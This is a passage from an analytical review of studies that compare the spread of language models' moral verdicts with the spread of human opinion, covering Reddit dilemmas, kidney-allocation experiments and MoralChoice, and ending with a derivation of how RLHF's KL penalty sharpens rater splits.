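On dilemmas where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the panel. A gap of 0.34 from an even split means a model gave the same answer in roughly 84 per cent of its runs.

A sensible baseline for these figures is the mean gap from always answering 50/50. The appendix reports almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each consensus level: 324 in each of the three bands from 0.5 to 0.8, and 323 in each of the two from 0.8 to 1.0. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, the baseline is 0.25. However they are spread, it must be between 0.20 and 0.30.

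An answerer that always gave the majority's verdict with complete certainty would also score 0.25. The table compares these two with the models and with a perfect model, whose answers would match the true split except for sampling noise. The three calculated rows assume an even spread within the bands, and the last of them also assumes 32 human votes and 32 model runs per dilemma.

| Answerer | Mean gap, all dilemmas | Mean gap, consensus 0.5 to 0.6 |
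|---|---|---|
| Panel of ten models | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI models | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Claude models | 0.28 | not stated |
| Always 50/50 (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Certain of the majority's answer (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Perfect model (calculated) | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On average, the OpenAI models did no better than answering 50/50 every time, the Claude models did slightly worse, and the panel did slightly better. The OpenAI average doesn't show that those models' answers are unrelated to human opinion, because they did better than 50/50 where most people agreed. Across the four bands above 0.6, their answers must have differed from the human split by about 0.23 on average, compared with 0.30 for a 50/50 answer. They did much worse than 50/50 where people were divided.

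Sampling noise explains only part of the gap. It affects the model's share as well as the human share, because the researchers estimated the model's share from a limited number of runs. Noise alone would produce a gap of 0.08, well below any of the measured gaps. Near an even split, noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.10, and the models' gaps were around three times that.

The appendix also gives scores at temperature 0, where every gap was 0.03 to 0.12 larger than at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest, 0.41. Always giving the majority's answer with certainty would have produced a gap of only 0.25, so Sonnet must often have chosen the minority's answer. At temperature 1 its gap fell to 0.29, an improvement that less certain answers alone can produce.

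All of this assumes that the consensus bands have fixed widths, as Russo and colleagues describe. But the 1,618 dilemmas are split almost as evenly as possible among the five bands, which seldom happens when real data are divided into bands of fixed width. If the researchers instead ranked the dilemmas and cut the list into fifths, the boundaries would not be at 0.6, 0.7 and so on, and the coin's score could be higher or lower than 0.25.

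### Which dilemmas and whose votes

The 1,618 dilemmas are 7.2 per cent of the collected posts. To reduce the risk that models had memorised them, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each rewritten post still resembled the forum's content, and kept only those it never flagged. The remaining dilemmas are therefore the least typical of the forum, and opinion may split differently on them than on the rest.

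The choice of posts also directly affects the average gap. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used the same forum but kept only the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement out of 3,272. On such posts, a coin flip would match the human split closely, while any model that strongly favoured one verdict would show a large gap. Mean gaps from different collections are comparable only if the levels of human consensus are similar.

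Another difference is that commenters judged the original post, while models judged the neutral retelling. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the two versions gave matching answers to 86 to 92 per cent of questions about the content, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. The check did not test whether they would reach the same verdict. A narrator's own account may win sympathy that a retelling loses, so the rewriting could explain some of the gap.

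The forum has five verdicts, but the dataset keeps only the two that put the narrator plainly in the right or in the wrong. It leaves out "no one is at fault", "everyone is at fault" and "more information needed". These made up 1.4 per cent of comments, too few to change the average much, but they were the commenters' only way to avoid choosing a side, and the models were not given that option.

In the published figures for the two remaining verdicts, 63 per cent of comments are against the narrator and 27 per cent are in favour, which leaves 10 per cent unexplained. The 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues has the two percentages reversed. It also says that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" on near-even splits, which the published version omits. That default matches the forum's overall leaning if the preprint's figures are right, but goes against it if the published ones are.

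Finally, the commenters chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. They write in English and, according to the paper, mostly share Western norms. They could also read other people's verdicts before posting their own.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Controlled experiments avoid several of these problems, because people and models see the same short descriptions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study with human participants. Only one patient in each pair can have the kidney, and the two can differ in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Nine pairs vary a single attribute, while the other five involve trade-offs, such as one between a 32-year-old with two children and an 18-year-old with none.

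The researchers tested nine models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the full set 60 times at temperature 1, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

People chose the less popular patient 17.31 per cent of the time. The models did so less often, from 0.24 per cent of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This comparison excludes Gemini 1.5 Pro.

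Seven of the eight model figures match the rate at which a model departed from its own usual choice, based on the answers to each pair listed in the paper's appendix. The exception is GPT-4o, whose answers imply 0.12 per cent, while the paper reports 2.98 per cent. The paper describes these as choices against the majority, which could wrongly suggest that models nearly always sided with most people.

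A low figure in this comparison means that a model gives consistent answers, whether or not most people agree with them. This distinction matters most for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the three pairs of patients who differed only in their number of dependants, it chose the patient with fewer dependants in 65, 82 and 92 per cent of runs, unlike most people. Those choices alone made up about 17 per cent of all its answers, close to the rate at which people chose against the majority.

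The coin is also a much weaker baseline here than on Reddit. The minority averages 17.31 per cent, so a 50/50 answer would be off by an average of 0.33, while complete certainty about the majority's choice would be off by only 0.17. Decisive answers produce only small errors when most questions are fairly clear. The same model could therefore do worse than a coin on the Reddit dilemmas and far better than one on these pairs, without any change in its confidence.

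Higher randomness didn't make the models vary as people do. At temperature 2, across ten runs each, none of the eight models that still gave readable answers departed from its usual choice more than about 7 per cent of the time. But presenting the pairs differently could have a large effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash made its less usual choice in only 2.02 per cent of answers, yet it switched its preferred patient in 43 per cent of pairs when the researchers shuffled their order. Its consistency across repeats therefore depended partly on seeing the questions in the same order.

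Another test used harder pairs of patients from experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models chose the less popular patient in several pairs. The models put more weight on expected years of life and the ability to work after the operation, while people put more on time spent waiting.

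Some models also followed rigid rules. In a test with eight types of patient, both DeepSeek models consistently put younger patients first, even if they drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always put lighter drinkers first, whatever their age. The 289 human participants generally favoured younger patients too, but sometimes chose an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and was less healthy. A model that applies one rule without exceptions will give the same answer in every run, so this lack of variation may come from how it weighs the attributes.

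### The option to flip a coin

Forced choices can hide hesitation, since a person who is torn still has to name a patient. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it across most of the pairs, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than any other model, but still much less than people did. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B never chose it at temperature 0 or 2.

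The paper shows the overall rates in charts, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of how often people flipped the coin. In a separate experiment with 132 people, four open models that never chose the coin predicted 54 to 58 per cent of people's decisions when there was no coin option, and 41 to 46 per cent when there was. If the models predicted people's choices of patient equally well in both conditions, people chose the coin in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. That assumption may not hold, because people who can flip a coin may name a patient mainly in the easier cases.

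Models' low rate of indecision did not depend much on wording. The researchers replaced the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", and models still rarely chose the third option. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin at temperature 2, but they often produced gibberish at that setting, so this is weak evidence of hesitation. Training on human choices did change the rate of indecision, as a later section covers.

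In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), then found the opposite pattern. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and the other did not. The kidney could go to either patient or to one chosen at random. Most people gave it to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models mostly chose at random.

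The models rated the patients as differing in responsibility for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people. But their answers also described letting the behaviour decide who gets the kidney as unfair. Extended reasoning, if anything, made them choose at random more often. The result was much the same when each question came in a separate conversation.

These models chose a lottery because they considered it fair, and they could be very confident in that choice. How often a model picks the random option is therefore a poor measure of its uncertainty. The same is true of people in the first experiment, since some may have flipped the coin on principle. Comparing the two studies also can't show whether newer models hesitate more, because the patients, the question and the set of models all changed.

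### Results from 2026

Two other studies suggest that low variation persists in more recent models. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people on the ambiguous dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues. Boundary mass, which is higher when more answers lie close to an even split, was 0.6 for people but at most 0.2 for the Claude 4.5 and GPT series. These models also had high cross-entropy, even though they agreed with people comparatively often about which action was better.

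The older Claude 3 Haiku came much closer to people, with a boundary mass of 0.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.762. Sauter and Schirmer count that cross-entropy as low, but if they used natural logarithms, a constant 50/50 answer would do better, at 0.693. Haiku may give uncertain answers about as often as people do, but not on the same dilemmas.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on 2,262 requests for social advice, such as whether to show or restrain an emotion. Only some of the requests raise moral questions. For each request, ten people chose between two actions, and each model wrote 20 replies, which another model classified by the action they recommended. Where people were evenly split, many models' share of replies recommending an action differed from the share of people choosing it by close to 0.50,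 the largest gap possible, and the average model recommended the same action in over 91 per cent of its replies.

Some of the gap between the models' answers and the human split comes from the instructions, which required the models to commit to one action. The small panels also exaggerate the gap. Some scenarios that divided ten people five to five would divide a larger group 60/40 or 70/30, and a model that always gave the more popular answer would be closer to that split than to an even one.

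Taubenfeld and colleagues also took one reply from each of ten models from different families, to match the ten people. Even on the most divisive scenarios, at least 83 per cent of these replies recommended the same action. Ten people drawn from an evenly divided population would show an average majority of only 62 per cent. In the Reddit panel, the gap of 0.30 near even splits similarly corresponds to about 80 per cent of answers on one side. A person who asks several chatbots about a contested question will therefore mostly get the same advice.

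### What repeated sampling can show

Repeated sampling can show that a model's answers vary less than people's, but it can't show why. The gap could come from post-training, a prompt that asks for a verdict, rigid weighting of one attribute, or earlier answers in the conversation. The gap also doesn't show that the models lack information about the disagreement, because neither of the two main studies asked its models to estimate how people would divide.

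Whether a single model's answers should vary as much as a population's is also debatable. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison on practical grounds, because when many users consult one system, its answers across all those conversations are what matter. Taubenfeld and colleagues similarly worry that a consistent model could push millions of users in the same direction. They identify the gap as a problem but do not argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the range of public opinion.

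Most models' answers vary less than an individual person's, but the gap is smaller than it is with a crowd. Claude 3.5 Haiku's 6.19 per cent is just inside the range of 6 to 20 per cent that Keswani and colleagues found when they gave people the same kidney case more than once, and the other models' figures are below that range. The comparison is loose because the models were given different cases, but it suggests that much of the difference between the models and the 17.31 per cent arises because that figure describes a crowd.

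People also differ from one another in consistent ways, which random variation in a model's answers does not reproduce. Dickerson and colleagues gave models 20 decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20. When the models had to choose between two patients, seeing the examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 60.5 to 57.2 per cent and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 58.5 to 64.2. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4 per cent, so the examples contained a pattern to learn. A model that chose at random with the right probabilities could match the human share on every pair and still give a series of answers that no real participant would give.

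## Whether models are less certain where people disagree more

A model tracks disagreement if its confidence falls as the consensus level falls, whatever its average confidence. A model with the right average confidence can still fail to do this if it has low confidence on cases that nearly everyone finds clear and high confidence on cases that divide people evenly.

Suppose that on four dilemmas, 95, 90, 60 and 55 per cent of people choose the majority answer, an average of 75 per cent. The table shows the probabilities that three invented models give to those answers. The correlation is between these probabilities and the human percentages, and can range from −1 to 1.

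| Model | 95% majority | 90% majority | 60% majority | 55% majority | Average confidence | Mean gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.175 | none |
| Reversed | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.350 | −1.00 |
| Sharp | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.692 | 0.599 | 0.819 | 0.069 | 0.99 |

The flat and reversed models have exactly the right average confidence, but neither is less certain on the disputed dilemmas. The sharp model is overconfident on all four dilemmas but still comes closest to people, because it is less confident where people disagree more. A temperature of 2 would turn its probabilities into the human shares, which no temperature could do for the other two models.

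Many studies compare the entropy of a model's answers with the entropy of people's answers, but entropy doesn't depend on which answer is favoured. Suppose 95%, 90%, 60% and 55% of people choose the majority answer on four two-option questions. A model that gave those answers probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45 would match people's entropies exactly while favouring the minority answer every time. A high correlation between entropies is therefore weak evidence of agreement unless the study also reports how often the model favours the majority answer.

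### Clear and ambiguous cases in MoralChoice

The 680 ambiguous dilemmas of Scherrer and colleagues come from a larger survey called MoralChoice, which also includes 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is plainly better. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one of the ambiguous dilemmas, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life.

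The researchers gave the survey to 28 models available in 2023 and computed the entropy of each model's answers, averaged over the six question forms. Most models strongly favoured the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. At this coarse level, models of that time were less certain where people could be expected to disagree.

Some of the smallest models were also uncertain in the clear cases, for different reasons. Three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the wording of the question or the order of the actions, so averaging across these versions of the question produced high entropy. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were consistent across versions but uncertain within each one, which, unlike the first pattern, resembles doubt about the scenario itself.

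Some models confidently favoured the answer that goes against common sense, even in clear cases. In a few scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models gave the worse action a probability of 0.75 or more. These scenarios included faking a foul in basketball, dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck and taking a shortcut in a marathon.

In the ambiguous dilemmas, seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Claude models, had an average entropy of only about 0.7 bits, roughly that of an 80/20 split. GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to prefer the same actions, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Their correlations with a group of mostly open-source models were at most 0.28, even though the models in that group also had consistent and fairly certain preferences. Two groups of models could therefore be fairly certain about the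 same dilemmas but favour different actions.

MoralChoice has no human vote shares for its ambiguous dilemmas, so it gives only limited evidence on whether models are less certain where people disagree more. The researchers wrote 100 of these dilemmas, used an OpenAI model to produce more, and kept those they found coherent. Some may divide people evenly and others 90/10. The clear scenarios also pair a good action with a bad one, while the ambiguous ones pair two unattractive actions. A model could therefore be less certain about the ambiguous scenarios because it recognises when one action is plainly bad, even if it can't tell which of them people disagree about most.

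### Newer models on the same dilemmas

In late 2025, Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, most of them newer, on dilemmas from the ambiguous half. They used the 302 of its 680 dilemmas that they could rewrite with added context and in which annotators agreed that exactly one action broke a moral rule. They turned off the models' extended reasoning where it was available. The comparisons below use the versions without the added context.

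Most of the newer models gave many probabilities near 0 or 1 on individual dilemmas. In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. On a subset of 108 dilemmas, 5.8 per cent of the probabilities from models available only through their developers' services were between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 14.1 per cent for open models. Larger models also seemed to give fewer probabilities in this range, with 6.5 per cent for those known to have over 100 billion parameters and 17.0 per cent for those with under 10 billion. However, only two models, both from DeepSeek, were in the over-100-billion group.

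Llama 2 7B, the oldest model in the set, had one of the flattest distributions. It also gave far more refusals and invalid answers than the others, so some of its apparent indecision may come from scoring a question form as 0.5 when it produced no valid answer.

Sauter and Schirmer asked 132 people about 20 of these dilemmas to see whether people agreed on them, in which case the models' greater decisiveness would be harmless. On 12 of the dilemmas, the share of people choosing the rule-breaking action was between 30% and 70%. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models fell in that range on at most four.

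The survey classes each answer as a preference for breaking the rule, a preference for keeping it, or ambiguous (a share between 0.4 and 0.6). Agreement is the proportion of the 20 dilemmas on which the model and the people fall into the same class. The table compares this with the average gap in probability and the cross-entropy. The two calculated rows assume that the human shares are spread evenly within and outside the 0.2 range.

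| Answerer | Agreement | Mean gap | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.256 | 0.894 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.261 | 0.762 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 1.664 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | 2.801 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.412 | 3.435 |
| Always 50/50 (calculated) | about 0.30 | about 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Exact match (calculated) | 1.00 | 0 | about 0.55 |

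GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement of any model, matching people's class on 13 dilemmas. But it also had one of the worst cross-entropies, because it gave near-certain answers, which score badly wherever a sizeable minority of people disagrees.

Some models also firmly chose the less popular answer. Under the same assumption as before, a model that was certain of the majority's answer on every dilemma would have a mean gap of about 0.30. GPT-5.1's gap of 0.412 is well above that, so it probably sided firmly with the minority on several dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap is close to 0.30, so the average alone does not show whether it did the same. People chose to break the rule 56.8 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models averaged 29 per cent and Anthropic's 34 per cent on the subset of 108. This suggests that when models disagreed with the majority, it was mostly because they favoured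 the rule.

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B looked as undecided as people, with between 10 and 13 of their 20 answers within 0.2 of an even split, compared with 12 for people. But their answers fell in the same class as people's on only six and seven dilemmas, and Sauter and Schirmer conclude that their indecision is mostly random noise. The calculated baseline supports this, since a program that answered 50/50 every time would match about six.

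Claude 3 Haiku is harder to classify because Sauter and Schirmer describe it as mirroring human hesitation, but its cross-entropy is worse than the 50/50 baseline's. Its leanings may still be informative, since the same answers might beat the baseline if their probabilities were moved closer to 50/50.

None of the 22 models beat this baseline without adjustment. Their cross-entropies ranged from 0.743 to 3.928. The comparison assumes natural logarithms, which the paper does not specify. It is very unlikely that the scores are in bits, because Llama 2's score would then be possible, given its mean gap, only if people split about 70/30 on nearly all of the 12 close dilemmas and were practically unanimous on the other eight.

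The scores also provide little evidence that Haiku's doubt is informed while Llama 2's is noise. Llama 2 has the lower cross-entropy and the smaller mean gap, and Haiku leads in agreement by three dilemmas. The human classes are also uncertain, because each participant saw one of four versions of each dilemma, which left about 33 answers for the version without added context. With samples of that size, an evenly divided population would fall outside the ambiguous class about 30 per cent of the time.

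The human data have other limits. About 86 per cent of participants had a European cultural background, 71 per cent were under 35, and all were told to go with their gut feeling. People who had time to reflect might be more divided on some dilemmas and less on others.

Adding context barely changed people's answers on dilemmas where nearly everyone already agreed, such as cases of obvious wrongdoing. It often changed models' answers a great deal, because the models had started from a more cautious position. This hints that models can be unsettled where people are firm, but the observation comes from reading individual examples, and Sauter and Schirmer report no correlation between each model's uncertainty and people's across the 20 dilemmas.

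### Opinion questions

Estimating a correlation precisely takes more than 20 questions, and people's opinions on them need to range from consensus to an even split. Moore and colleagues used 2,998 questions from American opinion surveys from 2017 to 2023, and another 38 from the Pew Research Center. The questions covered topics such as health, technology, values and social policy, so most were not moral dilemmas.

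The researchers tested ten open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, made up of five base models from the Llama and Mistral families and an instruction-trained version of each. The prompt listed the options and asked for the letter of the answer the model most agreed with. The researchers computed several measures of uncertainty from the next-token probabilities and compared each with the entropy of people's answers to the same question.

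Choice entropy, the most direct measure, uses only the probabilities of the listed letters, rescaled to add up to 1. Total entropy uses the model's whole vocabulary, and other versions use only the most likely tokens. Choice entropy, total entropy and most of the others correlated with human entropy at 0.5 or more in every model. The probability of the single most likely token correlated much more weakly.

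The same models were poor at identifying what people preferred. Their top choice matched the most popular option on 27 to 43 per cent of questions, compared with about 26.5 per cent for random picks. Their ranking of the options was close to random. Moore and colleagues conclude that models can match people's uncertainty without matching their preferences, as in the invented case where the model always picks the minority option.

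A simpler explanation for part of the correlation is that the questions had different numbers of options (3.77 on average), and entropy tends to rise with the number of options. If 60 per cent of people choose one answer and the rest divide equally among the others, the entropy is 0.97 bits with two options and 1.77 bits with five. A program that gave every option the same probability would have higher entropy on the five-option question too, so its entropies would correlate with people's even though it used no information about the topics.

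Moore and colleagues describe no adjustment for the number of options, so it is unclear how much of the 0.5 would remain among questions with the same number. Choice entropy does carry some information beyond the number of options. On a test of factual knowledge where every question had four options, most models were more often wrong when their choice entropy was high. But a question can be hard to answer without dividing people, so the opinion results need a similar test with a fixed number of options. Dividing each entropy by the maximum possible for that question's number of options would be another simple check.

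### Moral themes in texts

*Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models* (Falk and Lapesa, 2025) is more closely related to morality. Its annotators labelled the moral themes or values in a text, though they did not judge whether anything was right or wrong. For example, one annotator might label a tweet calling for humility and compassion in a leader as care, while another might label it as fairness.

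The researchers used three English datasets: about 35,000 tweets and 16,000 Reddit posts labelled for moral foundations such as care, fairness and loyalty, and 9,000 arguments labelled for values such as honesty. For each text, they computed the entropy of the annotators' decisions on each label and averaged the results. They did the same for versions of two older language models, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, trained in five ways. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of entropies.

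| Model and training | Arguments | Reddit posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.505 |
| RoBERTa, shares of annotators | 0.253 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Flan-T5, majority labels | 0.070 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Flan-T5, each annotator's labels separately | 0.144 | 0.074 | 0.003 |
| Flan-T5, number of annotators choosing each label | 0.092 | 0.202 | 0.478 |

RoBERTa reached 0.505 on the tweets when trained on majority labels alone, almost as high as with the full shares. A model can therefore learn something about where annotators disagree from labels that don't record the disagreement. This may be because majority labels are less predictable on ambiguous texts, so a model trained on them remains less certain there. The uncertainty for this version came from averaging five separately trained copies, which may also have helped.

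On Reddit posts, as on the invented dilemmas, a model that came closer to people's average uncertainty was not necessarily better at identifying where they disagreed. The version of Flan-T5 that predicted the number of annotators came closest to people's average uncertainty, with an average entropy error of 0.002, but its correlation with their uncertainty across posts was only 0.202. RoBERTa trained on the shares was too uncertain on average, with an error of 0.087, but its correlation was twice as high.

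Flan-T5 became far too uncertain about the tweets when it was trained on each annotator's labels separately, with an average error of 0.307, and its uncertainty had practically no correlation with how much people disagreed. This method gives the model the same text several times with different people's labels, so it might be expected to reproduce their disagreement.

On the Reddit posts, the models trained on annotators' disagreement matched people more closely where the annotators were divided, but stayed too uncertain where the annotators agreed. Falk and Lapesa suggest stopping the training earlier or treating clear and disputed texts differently during training.

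The models' uncertainty also varied with features of the text differently from human disagreement. In the arguments dataset, annotators disagreed more about longer texts, but models trained on majority labels were less uncertain about them. Length, vocabulary, emotional tone and similar features together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in human disagreement on these arguments, against 5 to 16 per cent of the variation in the models' uncertainty. Much of the human disagreement therefore has other sources. Falk and Lapesa point to annotators' backgrounds and values, which the datasets don't record.

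These correlations probably understate how well the models track disagreement. Each text had only three to five annotators, and in Kohli's data the entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of 100 votes. A correlation of 0.535 may therefore be closer to the highest achievable value than it looks. But part of it could come from texts with no moral content, which are easy for both people and models. The results don't apply to a chatbot's verdict on a dilemma, because judging a dilemma is a different task from finding moral themes in a tweet.

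### Other signs of doubt

Even when one model's confidence is uninformative, disagreement among several models might help identify cases that people dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tests this on general tasks where people sort texts into categories. The researchers held out one of three human coders at a time and compared the models with that person, so that they didn't use the same votes to judge both a text's difficulty and the models' accuracy. The models agreed with the held-out coder much less on texts that divided the coders, and they also disagreed more with one another on those texts.

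This may not carry over to moral advice. The models that Taubenfeld and colleagues compared mostly agreed with one another even where people were evenly split, and Russo and colleagues' panel differed most from people on such dilemmas. Models that share a preference will agree with one another on a contested case, so comparing their answers will not reveal that people disagree.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdicts tended to survive edits to the story when they had low entropy across repeated answers, and changed more often when they were uncertain. But Sauter and Schirmer found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which were decisive on the original dilemmas, often reversed their answers when a new version described someone's suffering or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule.

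Another approach is to let the model decline to choose. Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely did so in the kidney cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators and a set of models answered legal philosophy questions by choosing one of two opposing options or "Hard to Say". Here, by contrast, the most common mismatch for most models was that the model chose "Hard to Say" when an annotator took a side. The models also tended to choose it on the same broad types of question as the annotators did.

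The researchers take this to mean that most of the models' errors were mild. However, their scheme can count a model as overconfident only when an annotator chose "Hard to Say". If annotators seldom chose it, overconfident mismatches would be rare no matter how decisive the models were. We therefore can't tell from the relative frequency of the mismatches alone whether models hesitate too much.

Evidence on stated confidence in moral answers is thinner still. In the small study of Llama 3.1 8B, the stated ratings barely varied in one set of dilemmas, so they could hardly have been lower where people disagreed more. Stated confidence in competing answers also may not add up to 100 per cent, as probabilities would. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each of four mutually exclusive answers to factual questions. When the answer was presented as the model's own,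 the four figures added up to between about 198 and 315 per cent, depending on the method. If the same happens with moral questions, a stated confidence of 70 per cent in "acceptable" does not imply 30 per cent in "unacceptable". A researcher would have to ask about both answers and rescale the figures before comparing them with a human split.

Extended reasoning might help, since it gives a model room to consider both sides before it answers. When Sauter and Schirmer turned it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the rule-breaking action moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points on the original dilemmas. Confidence on individual dilemmas could still have changed, because a rise of 30 percentage points on one and a fall of 30 on another would leave the average the same.

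*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tests whether models can predict how annotators will divide, rather than how confident the models are. Reasoning step by step improved the predictions of models trained on human preferences. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse, perhaps because that training rewards reaching a single correct answer.

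## Why training makes moral answers more decisive

Post-training could make a model more decisive by rewarding it for reaching a single correct answer. It could also do so through preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a base model into a chatbot. As Xiao, Li and colleagues explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), developers first train the base model on examples of good replies. The model then writes pairs of replies to the same requests, and human raters pick the better reply in each pair. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any reply. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit errors in the scores.

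### What happens to a 70/30 split

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the reply "acceptable" to "unacceptable" in the case of the brother's graduate school. The usual reward model assumes that the difference between the two replies' rewards equals the log-odds of a rater preferring the first, which are ln(s / (1 − s)) when a share s of raters prefer it. The fitted difference is therefore ln(7/3), or 0.847.

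Let p₀ be the model's probability of "acceptable" before this training and p its probability afterwards. If the rewards are r₁ for "acceptable" and r₂ for "unacceptable", training looks for the p that maximises

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ − b [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the trained model from the starting model, and b is the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

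new log-odds = old log-odds + (r₁ − r₂) / b

The table shows where the model ends up when the reward difference is 0.847.

| Probability before training | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Only one of the nine results matches the raters. A model that already matches them at 0.70 moves away from them, even with b = 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as new evidence. If the starting model already reflects people's opinions, training counts those opinions twice, which may explain the shift.

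Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. It also holds for direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model. They report that developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1. If b is 0.1 and the model is equally likely to give either answer before training, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a 99.9999/0.0001 split in the model's answers.

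In theory, this kind of overconfidence is reversible. If the model starts at even odds, its log-odds after training are the raters' log-odds divided by b, so a temperature of 1/b would restore every split exactly, including the difference between a 70/30 dilemma and a 95/5 one. If it starts at 0.70 and b = 0.1, a temperature of 10 would give 0.72. Preference training would then make the model more extreme without removing its information about where people disagree.

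These results assume that raters choose the verdict they personally agree with and represent the population of interest, that the reward model recovers their split exactly, and that training reaches the best possible p. In practice, developers may stop early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The value of b means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing b by ten.

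The first assumption is the least realistic. Raters mostly compare whole replies and may choose the clearer or more helpful one, whatever its verdict. If the verdict did not affect their choices, the reward difference between verdicts would be zero and this training would not change the model's moral leanings.

Some sharpening may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this may be random error. The reward model receives the same 70/30 votes whether raters share a view but apply it inconsistently or 30 per cent of them firmly hold the opposite moral view. Amplifying the majority's choice reduces error in the first case but removes the minority's view from the model's answers in the second.

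### Preference collapse and proposed remedies

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for cases where a trained model practically ignores a minority preference. They emphasise the influence of the starting model. In the table's last row, the model initially gives 0.01 to the answer that most raters prefer, and training with b = 1 raises this only to 0.02. Training with b = 0.1 makes the model favour that answer almost completely. A large b therefore preserves the starting model's lean, while a small b exaggerates the raters' preference.

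In experiments with two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, the researchers found that the starting model usually gave one of two sampled replies almost all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. The researchers suggest that length may explain the starting model's imbalance, since the probability of a longer reply is the product of more token probabilities. This would matter less for one-word verdicts than for full explanations.

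Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, but removing it would not help. Without any penalty, a reward model that reflected a 51/49 preference would push the model to give the majority's answer every time. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that the penalty preserves some variety on planning tasks but lowers training accuracy. The penalty causes difficulty because a single number, b, controls both how varied the answers are and how closely the model keeps to its starting point.

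Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, separates the two. A weight a rewards entropy, and b now controls only the pull towards the starting model. For two answers the result is

new log-odds = (b × old log-odds + reward difference) / a

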